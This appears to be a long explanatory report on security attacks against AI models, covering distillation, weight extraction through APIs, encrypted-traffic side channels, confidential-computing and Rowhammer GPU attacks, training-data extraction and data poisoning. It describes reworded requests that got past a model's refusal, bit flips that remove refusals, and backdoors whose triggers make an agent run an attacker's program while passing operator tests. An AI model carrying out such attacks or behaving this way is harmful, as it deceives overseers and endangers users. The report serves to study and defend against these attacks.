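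The point about release dates is weak. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that copies that quickly could also release its own model soon afterwards. But Anthropic isn't neutral either, since it competes with these companies and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The agencies' advisory may rest partly on evidence from the same American companies. Even so, the accounts are so specific and detailed that it would be surprising if no large-scale copying had taken place.

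How much the copying contributed is far less certain, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure what a student model learned from them. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report gives no figures. Anthropic also warns that a student model can pick up dangerous abilities from its teacher without the safeguards.

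American companies disagree about the remedy. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a digest labelled as AI-generated, describes a July letter from Nvidia's chief executive, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The letter asked policymakers not to confuse a legitimate way of building models with unauthorised access to data. The companies have a commercial interest in open models, but the distinction is sound. Legitimate and illicit campaigns use the same training method, and a campaign is illicit because it uses false identities and stolen payment cards and breaks the provider's terms.

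### Calculating weights from answers

Distillation trains a new model to imitate another, but attackers can also recover some of the original model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial models using little more than basic linear algebra and a permissive customer API.

The attack targets the last step of a language model's computation. By then the network has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, while the hidden dimension of the attacked models was one or a few thousand. Because the scores are computed from a much shorter list of numbers,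 they cannot all vary independently.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens, "cat", "dog", "sun" and "rain", and a hidden dimension of two. Call its two hidden numbers *a* and *b*. The final layer scores "cat" as *a*, "dog" as *b*, "sun" as *a* + *b*, and "rain" as 2*a* − *b*. An attacker knows none of this and simply collects the scores after four different prompts:

| Prompt | cat | dog | sun | rain |
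|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Row C is twice row A minus row B, and row D is three times row B minus row A. Every new row will be a mixture of A and B, however many prompts the attacker adds, because the model has only two numbers to vary. The number of independent rows in a table is called its rank. Here the rank is two, so the hidden dimension is two.

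The table also reveals something about the weights. In every row, the score for "sun" equals "cat" plus "dog", and "rain" equals twice "cat" minus "dog". The final layer encodes these relationships. The attacker can't recover how the model represents *a* and *b* internally, since many pairs of hidden numbers would produce the same scores. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered the layer only up to a transformation of the hidden numbers.

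With a real model, the attacker needs slightly more prompts than the hidden dimension. Rounding errors make every row look slightly independent of the others, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much each additional direction contributes. The contributions stay substantial up to the hidden dimension and then drop sharply.

Commercial services showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers steer the output by adding a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used this bonus to raise unlikely tokens into the visible few, then corrected the displayed probabilities for it. By repeating this, they could reconstruct the complete list of scores a few tokens at a time.

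For less than $20, researchers extracted the entire final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they agreed not to publish, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000. These results weren't enough to run a copy of any of the models, because all the earlier layers remained unknown. They mattered more because they showed that an ordinary customer could calculate exact weights that the company had meant to keep secret.

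OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The paper suggested, for example, that a provider could refuse requests that combine token bonuses with reported probabilities, or add a little noise to the numbers. Those changes make the attack much more expensive but take a useful feature away from some honest customers. They don't protect against distillation, which needs only the model's text output.

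### Reading encrypted conversations

An eavesdropper on a network has no account with the provider and sees only encrypted traffic. Encryption hides a message's content but hardly changes its length and doesn't hide when it was sent. Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The eavesdropper can therefore record a long series of packet sizes and the time between packets.

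In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues worked out each token's length from packet sizes and had a language model guess the text that fitted those lengths. They reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. Some providers then began padding packets or grouping tokens, which hides the length of each token.

Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft asked whether the overall pattern of encrypted traffic would still reveal a conversation's topic. For *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), they wrote 100 variations of a question about the legality of money laundering and took more than 11,000 unrelated questions from Quora. They sent these to 28 models from major providers, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only packet sizes and timing.

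For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a scale where 100% means ranking every target conversation above every non-target conversation. Surveillance is harder than this score implies. If only one conversation in 10,000 concerns the target topic, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or also simulated that ratio, setting the classifier to flag only the conversations it scored highest. For many models, it raised no false alarms and still caught between 5% and 20% of the target conversations.

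A government monitoring an internet provider could tolerate missing most of these conversations. If the classifier catches one in ten, and each detection is independent, someone who has ten such conversations has about a 65% chance of being noticed. But an eavesdropper has to train a classifier for each topic and service, and the experiment covered only one topic, with short questions. Real conversations move between topics, and a journalist's questions about money laundering may produce much the same traffic as a launderer's.

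The researchers tried three remedies: adding random padding to each packet, sending tokens in batches, and inserting dummy packets. Each weakened the classifiers, but none stopped them completely. Padding leaves the timing intact, batching makes the answer appear in bursts, and dummy packets use more bandwidth. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections by the time Microsoft published the work. OpenAI, for instance, adds a field of random length to its streamed messages. Users who want to avoid the leak can turn streaming off where the service allows it, so that the whole answer arrives at once.

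### Tapping the memory of a protected server

Network encryption ends at the provider's server, where the model needs the text in readable form. Whoever runs the server could in principle read both the text and the model's weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps a customer's work in a protected area, encrypts whatever it writes to memory, and holds the key inside the chip, where even the machine's administrator should be unable to read it. A bank could then run its private model on a rented machine, after using attestation to check that the protection is on.

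*TEE.fail* (October 2025), by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, broke this arrangement with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket on a server using DDR5, the current standard for server memory. The board let them record all traffic between the processor and the memory. This traffic was encrypted, but recent Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted result.

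An observer without the key can still learn from repeated scrambled values. Suppose an address can hold only "yes" or "no", and the observer sees P, Q, Q, P. The first and last values must match, and learning any one of the four would reveal them all. The researchers watched the protected software that signs attestation reports. Each signature uses a new secret number, and repeated patterns in memory revealed enough of the calculation for them to recover it. Anyone who has a signature and its secret number can compute the signing key.

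Anyone with the key can make an ordinary machine pass as a protected one. The bank's software would accept the signature and send its weights and customer data to a server whose owner can read both. Nvidia's AI processors have their own memory inside the chip package, where a board of this kind cannot be inserted. The attack still reaches them indirectly, because their confidential mode depends on a protected area in the main processor. The researchers showed that with forged credentials for that area, they could run AI work outside any protection while the customer's checks still passed.

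The attacker has to open the server, insert the board and have administrator rights on the machine. A technician in the data centre, a dishonest hosting company or police who have seized the building could do this, but a remote hacker could not. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside what their products promise to resist, and Nvidia said that physical security reduces the risk. These replies describe the specifications fairly, but distrust of whoever owns the building is one of the main reasons customers pay for confidential computing. The attack changes little in a well-guarded data centre run by a company the customer trusts, but an attestation report from a cheap machine rented from a stranger is much weaker evidence than it was before October 2025.

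### Listening to a chip

A chip also leaks information through its power use and radio emissions. Transistors draw current when they switch, and the changing current produces radio waves, so both signals depend on the calculation. Cryptographers have used such signals since the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards.

In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues at North Carolina State University applied the method to Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for cameras and other devices. They held a probe near the chip while it ran a neural network and recorded its electromagnetic emissions. The network runs its layers in order, so the recording divides into one segment per layer. They compared the first layer's signal with those of many candidate layers run on the same kind of chip, and kept the best match. Once they had identified that layer, they moved on to the next, so they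 didn't have to guess the whole network at once.

They recovered the design of the networks with 99.91% accuracy, including the type and size of each layer. They did not recover the weights, so a thief would still have to train the copied design, and for many language models the design is public anyway. *BarraCUDA*, by Horváth and colleagues, extracted weights from networks on a different device, Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and similar machines. Owners of these boards have some reason to worry because an attacker can buy one and measure it at home for weeks. A data-centre GPU would be a much harder target because it runs enormous models for many customers at once, next to hundreds of other noisy machines. Anybody close enough to hold a probe to it probably has easier ways of getting the weights.

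### Recovering the training data

A finished model can also reveal the documents its developer trained it on, even to someone who intercepts nothing and is only allowed to ask it questions. Ordinary software has no close counterpart to this. A word processor doesn't contain the documents its programmers used to test it, so someone who wants those documents has to break into wherever they are stored. The closest parallel is probably official statistics, from which analysts can sometimes reconstruct an individual's census answers.

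Language models can leak their training data because they learn by predicting the next token, and remembering a passage that occurs many times in the data is one good way to do that. To have an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly, a model needs to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. Such accuracy would be remarkable for new prose, so a model that achieves it has almost certainly stored the passage in some form. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used this reasoning in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book to that standard.

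Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could read the probabilities directly. Commercial services reveal much less and try to refuse requests to reproduce books. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, Feder Cooper and two colleagues tested four of them in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without any trick and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team tried many altered versions of the request until one worked. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

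Developers have since replaced all four models. A famous novel is also about the easiest text to extract, because the web contains many copies and quotations of it, and the researchers had the real text to check against. Someone trying to extract a patient's record would be looking for a document that may have appeared only once in the training data, and couldn't easily tell a genuine record from a plausible invention. The danger is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on a small private dataset and makes several passes over it, since repetition encourages memorisation. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not help, because whatever the model memorised remains in its weights and in every copy of them.

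Industrial espionage used to leave the thief with much of the work still to do. The files Ding took described how to build a supercomputer, but his company would still have needed the chips, the engineers and months of training to produce a model. Stolen weights contain the result of that work and need only suitable hardware to run. Distillation gives the copier less than stolen weights would, but it requires no break-in. Each request may look like ordinary use, and the provider can't refuse all such requests without closing its business.

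## Can an attack on a chip's memory change what a model does?

An attacker can damage a model by changing its weights in the memory of the chip that runs it, without touching the file they came from. The technique, called Rowhammer, exploits a physical weakness in computer memory that researchers first reported publicly in 2014. In 2025 a group at the University of Toronto used it on an Nvidia GPU to reduce the accuracy of good image classifiers to the level of random guessing. By August 2026, later versions let an attacker take control of the whole computer and get past the protection Nvidia had recommended.

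### How reading one row changes another

DRAM, the usual type of working memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read even one bit, the chip must activate the whole row, copying its contents into a buffer. The charge leaks away by itself, so the chip refreshes every row dozens of times a second, reading each cell and restoring its charge.

Every activation also slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. Normally the next refresh repairs the damage. But if a program activates one row thousands of times between two refreshes, which it can do just by reading its own data, the charge in a weak cell nearby can change so much that the chip reads the opposite value. The next refresh then makes the error last, because the chip restores the cell to the value it has just read.

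The weakness has grown as manufacturers have packed memory cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the first bit flip took about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in a low-power type.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh, a circuit that detects frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers hide the important ones by activating decoy rows as well. Activating decoys takes time, and GPU memory responds slowly. On the card the Toronto group attacked, the weakest cells needed about 12,000 activations to flip. A simple program managed roughly 100,000 activations between refreshes, or only about 4,000 per row across 24 rows. By running many threads in parallel, the group reached nearly 500,000, or about 21,000 per row.

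### Why one flip can ruin a model

Many models store each weight in 16-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the fraction. The value is 2<sup>exponent − 15</sup> × (1 + fraction/1024), so the damage from a flip depends heavily on which bit it hits:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
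| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11110 (30) | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. To change that bit, an attacker needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1, and most flips on GPUs go in that direction. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues counted 347 such flips out of 379 on one card.

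A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs of about 1, and weights of a few hundredths, half of them negative. The total is usually within a few units of zero. If one weight becomes 32,768, the total is about 32,768 whatever the other 999 inputs are. In the next layer, this output outweighs the other inputs to each neuron that reads it. By the last layer, the scores can depend almost entirely on the damaged weight, so the network gives much the same answer for every picture. Some networks rescale the numbers between layers, but that shrinks the useful ones too. The program doesn't crash, because the hardware can multiply by 32,768 as easily as by 0.5.

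Lin, Qu and Saileshwar attacked the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They hammered four of its several hundred memory banks and flipped eight bits. They tested the effect on five well-known image classifiers using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They report that a single flip brought each of the five below 1% accuracy, and that one fell from 80% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve across ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

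The attack assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same card, as customers of some cloud services do. The attacker needs permission to run a program but no special privileges. They look for weak cells in their own share of the memory, then release that memory so that the victim's weights end up there. The group found no flips on an RTX 3080 gaming card or on an A100, a data-centre processor that uses a different type of memory, HBM. They tested few cards because GPU memory is soldered in place, so testing different memory chips requires another card, which can cost thousands of dollars.

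Nvidia confirmed the problem and advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows AI work by up to 10%, so many owners and some cloud providers leave it off.

### From wrong answers to control of the computer

Three independent teams went further in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. They targeted page tables, the records a GPU uses to find each program's data and keep programs out of each other's memory. Nvidia GPUs store these tables in the same memory as everything else. Flipping a bit in a table entry makes the entry point to a different place, and the attackers arranged the memory so that this place held another of their own page tables. They could then edit that table like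 ordinary data and give themselves access to any address on the card.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) again attacked an A6000 with error correction off. They found 34 bit flips in six memory banks, nine of them in usable positions. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, but taking over the GPU's memory then took less than 20 seconds. They could read a language model's weights, so the attack can also be used to steal a model. In 44 of 1,000 attempts, they recovered a secret key that an Nvidia cryptography library had kept in GPU memory for less than a millisecond.

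They also sabotaged models without changing the weights, so an operator who compared the weights in memory with the original file would find no difference. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, relies on an Nvidia library, cuBLAS, for much of its arithmetic. The relevant code contains 5,436 branch instructions, points where a program may jump to a different step. Disabling one of these cut the accuracy of the same five image classifiers, which had ranged from 57% to 80%, to about 0.1%, and changed their running time by less than 7%.

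The last step was to get from the GPU to the rest of the computer. The researchers had switched on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that can limit which parts of main memory a GPU may reach. They got around it through Nvidia's driver, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system. The driver did not properly check the length of messages from the GPU, so the researchers could use a false length to overwrite protected memory and gain full administrator rights.

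The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reached main memory, but only with the IOMMU off. GDDRHammer provides the best evidence of how common the weakness is. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found bit flips on 16 of 17 A6000s but on none of the eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation. They got more flips by hammering the rows on both sides of the target. Once they had found a suitable flip, the attack took an average of 63 seconds to reach main memory over 100 trials. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the researchers later told Ars Technica that the RTX 3060, a gaming card, is also vulnerable.

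An attacker with an ordinary account on a workstation, or a malicious program that the workstation's owner has downloaded, can carry out these takeovers even if no two customers share a card. Nvidia repeated its advice about error correction to Hu's team and told the GPUBreach team that it might update its security notice.

### How GPUThor got past error correction

Error correction had stopped all the earlier GPU attacks because their bit flips were sparse. The cards appear to store eight check bits for every 16-byte block of data, with each check bit calculated from a different selection of the data bits. When the GPU reads the block, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A single flip produces a pattern of mismatches that identifies the bad bit, and the hardware corrects it. Two flips produce a pattern that shows there is an error but not where it is. Three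 can produce the same pattern as a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and records a successful repair.

An attacker therefore needs several flips in one small block, and the chance of that rises with the square of the number of flips. A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. If flips landed at random, GPUHammer's rate of 16 per gigabyte would put two in the same block roughly once in every half a million gigabytes. A rate of 377,000 per gigabyte would produce about 1,000 such blocks in every gigabyte.

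Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached that rate on an RTX A5000 in *GPUThor*. Earlier attacks on GPUs had used about as many activations on each decoy row as on each important row. The group found a way to stop the GPU from merging repeated reads of the same row, and discovered that target row refresh acted only about once every 72 refresh commands. They could then hammer the important rows 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer had. With error correction off, they found 306 blocks with two flips in a quarter of a gigabyte of the A5000's memory, close to the random estimate.

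The attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Cards on which the team found no flips | Worked with error correction on | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | RTX 3080, A100 | No | Wrong answers |
| GeForge | 18 | Not known | No | Control of the computer |
| GPUBreach | 45 | RTX 3080 laptop version, L4 | No | Control of the computer |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | RTX 6000 Ada | No | Access to all main memory |
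| GPUThor | About 114,000 | RTX 3080 laptop version, RTX 4090, Ada workstation cards, A10, A30, L4, L40 | Yes | Control of the computer |

Some of the differences between the first four come from variation between individual cards. Hu and colleagues used the same method on different A6000s and got anywhere from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. Variation between cards can't explain GPUThor's figure, which is more than 25 times the highest of those.

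GPUThor also flipped bits on the A4000 and A4500, but Lin and colleagues could test it with error correction enabled only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other cards did not offer the setting. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that the A6000 detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering, and one triple flip that it miscorrected. Each detected error stops every program on the card until somebody resets the card, which can take 20 minutes in a cloud data centre. Within 18 hours, the card had reported itself as defective and eligible for replacement.

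The researchers also used the miscorrected triple flip to gain administrator rights on the computer, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors worked too, but only with the IOMMU off. Programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after a detected error, and the attackers needed less than one. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the attack then took a few minutes at most. These tests assumed that the attacker had sole use of a workstation's GPU.

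Press reports have both overstated and understated the researchers' results. The researchers tested only one of the four card models with error correction on, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* described a takeover of all four that way. The researchers' paper reports administrator access on the A6000, which would let an attacker run any code, but Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, stated that they had not managed to run code of their choice through the corrupted data.

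Nvidia issued a new notice on 21 August, four days before the paper came out. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among scientists, summarised it for the people who run its machines. Nvidia now recommends using error correction together with the IOMMU, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, reviewing who shares each GPU, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. A new driver can't fully fix this because the weakness is in the memory chips. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November.

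### Who is exposed, and to what

The risk is confirmed only for Ampere-generation workstation and gaming cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest models generally run on data-centre processors with HBM, and none of these teams has flipped a bit on one. But earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in HBM2 memory chips after about 20,000 activations, according to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, so HBM has the physical weakness too. The H100 and newer processors have error correction inside the memory chips, which may hide single flips. GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips on the A6000 as GPUHammer had a year earlier, so a failed attack on a newer card may only mean that nobody has found the right pattern yet.

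The attacker also has to run a program on the target's GPU. Sending questions to a chatbot doesn't give someone precise enough control over memory accesses to do this. The risk is therefore low for a company that rents a whole machine and runs only software it trusts. The advice matters much more for a university that lets hundreds of students run code on a few A6000s. Sims found no reports of Rowhammer attacks outside research when the April papers appeared.

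Most of this happened first on ordinary computers. Researchers had used Rowhammer for a decade to take over machines through their main processors, and Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (*ECC.fail*, 2025) defeated error correction on servers with DDR4 memory before anyone did so on a GPU. Unlike a hardware trojan, the weakness is not deliberate, but it still comes from the memory's manufacturer, and buyers can't replace the soldered chips.

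A damaged AI model fails less visibly than an ordinary program. A flipped bit in an ordinary program's instructions often causes a crash, which alerts the operator, but a damaged classifier still returns a valid category at normal speed. The file on disk also still matches its published hash, because the change happened in memory after the computer loaded the file.

An operator who regularly runs a few inputs with known answers would notice an accuracy of 0.1%. Reloading the model removes the damaged weights, but the attacker can repeat the attack. A subtler change would be harder to catch. Coalson and colleagues' *PrisonBreak*, which the GPUThor paper cites, proposes removing a language model's refusals with at most 25 chosen bit flips. An attacker with GPUBreach's control over memory could write any weights they liked, without needing weak memory cells in the right places. They could add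 a backdoor that leaves the answers to the operator's test questions unchanged.

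## How does an attacker corrupt a model through its training data?

A model learns its weights from training examples, so an attacker who can change the examples can change what the model learns without direct access to the model. A toy spam filter shows how little the attacker has to do.

The filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. All weights start at zero. When the filter lets spam through during training, the training program adds 1 to the weight of each word in that message. When the filter blocks a harmless message, the program subtracts 1 from each. The training set has three messages, and an attacker wrote the last one:

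| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| win prize | spam |
| team lunch | harmless |
| win prize heron | harmless |

On the first pass "win prize" gets through by mistake, so "win" and "prize" each rise to 1. The filter then blocks "win prize heron", which the attacker labelled harmless, so "win" and "prize" fall back to 0 and "heron" falls to −1. The second pass repeats these changes, leaving "heron" at −2. On the third pass "win" and "prize" rise to 1 again, but the attacker's message now adds up to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and gets through. The filter's output now matches every label, so training stops.

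The finished filter blocks "win prize" and delivers "team lunch", so a tester who doesn't know about "heron" will find nothing wrong. But spam that includes the word gets delivered. Training on more ordinary mail wouldn't fix this, because messages without "heron" never change that word's weight. A neural network can learn a rule from a few examples in the same way if nothing else in the data contradicts it.

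"Heron" is the trigger of a backdoor. Data poisoning can also be cruder. An attacker who labelled hundreds of messages at random would make the filter worse, which ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* calls a nontargeted attack. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that large networks tolerate a great many random errors, but that a tiny number of deliberately chosen ones can do harm. Other attackers want to change a model's answers on one subject, for example to make a chatbot recommend a certain make of car. This attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about cars may get the bad answer, including the developer's testers.

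### Routes into the training set

Some image datasets, including some used for Apertus, list only the web addresses of their pictures. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anybody can take over the name and put new pictures at those addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets and calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for about $60 a year. One of them, COYO-700M, was released during their study, and on that day 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

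To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, the researchers bought some of the domains. They served no pictures, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures, and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model misidentified a picture they had chosen in advance. When they instead tried to make an image generator's safety filter reject a harmless picture as indecent, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

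Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack because developers train on snapshots of it, not on the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit stays in any snapshot taken before they do. The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About a third of the corrections in their records came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into 1% to 25% of articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below those figures.

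The maintainers of six image datasets responded by publishing a hash of every picture, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops the expired-domain attack but also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their warning still came without hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended taking articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors clean it up. They estimated that editors undo 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

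Web comments reach a much wider range of pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers train on. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of these pages, then ran the copies through the cleaning steps of Dolma 3, a public dataset. The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived also passed the filters for layout, language and quality.

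Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, or about one success for every 750 random pages. Getting 250 documents into the final data would therefore take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible for an automated program. Most attempts fail only because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments. Both estimates are probably too low, because the team posted nothing on live websites and so didn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would have removed.

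Fine-tuning data is mostly private, but companies hire contractors to write example answers, and an attacker could become one or bribe one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions this route but adds that researchers have studied its practicality less. Corrupting the ratings that people give a model's answers may take more effort. In an experiment cited in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), Rando and Tramèr could not plant a backdoor that worked on every request when they poisoned less than about 5% of the ratings.

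Data written by another model can carry traits that no reader would notice. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no words, yet under some conditions a fresh copy of the same model began to answer in German after being trained on them. Earlier research found that this kind of transfer works only if both models start from the same weights. Apertus was therefore at little risk of it from the four other companies' models that wrote some of its data. A company that trains each new version of its model on the old version's answers is at greater risk.

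### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need to poison 260 million tokens to corrupt a model that trains on 260 billion, so large models looked fairly safe. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents could corrupt a model regardless of how much data it trains on.

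The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for making good use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

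Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this fairly harmless effect because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into an assistant.

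The test measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text the models produced when continuing 300 passages with and without the trigger. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. An increase of 50 with the trigger already indicated noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

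The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the largest. The toy filter suggests that the extra clean data made so little difference because it never contained the trigger, so training on it did little to weaken the connection.

Other behaviours followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether those made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

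The study did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic adds in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data, rather than producing enough documents, because someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. The findings may also not apply to models trained on more data relative to their size. The smaller Apertus model trained on about 500 tokens per weight in its latest round alone, while no model in this experiment trained on more than about 40.

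### Planting something dangerous

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a dangerous behaviour that would survive the rest of training. They targeted an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They wanted the trigger to make the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison, then gave them three rounds of clean training, on example answers, human preferences and practice tasks.

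One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The team also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a forum answer or a change log, and stated the rule as fact.

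The factual style worked much better. After all the clean training, these were the shares of test requests on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries:

| Weights | File path | Rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With fake transcripts, the largest model reached only 3.2% and 0.0%. Poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean ones on ability tests. Counting 32 tries as one overstates how well the attack works on a single request, but an attacker who can reach many users needs only one success.

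At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 in the earlier study. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents with the punctuation trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. With 50,000 documents, the figure was only 0.8%, which suggests that chance played a large part, and each figure comes from a single training run. The backdoor can therefore persist weakly at low doses, but there is no evidence that 250 documents would produce a working attack of this kind. The team did not test low doses with the more effective file-path trigger.

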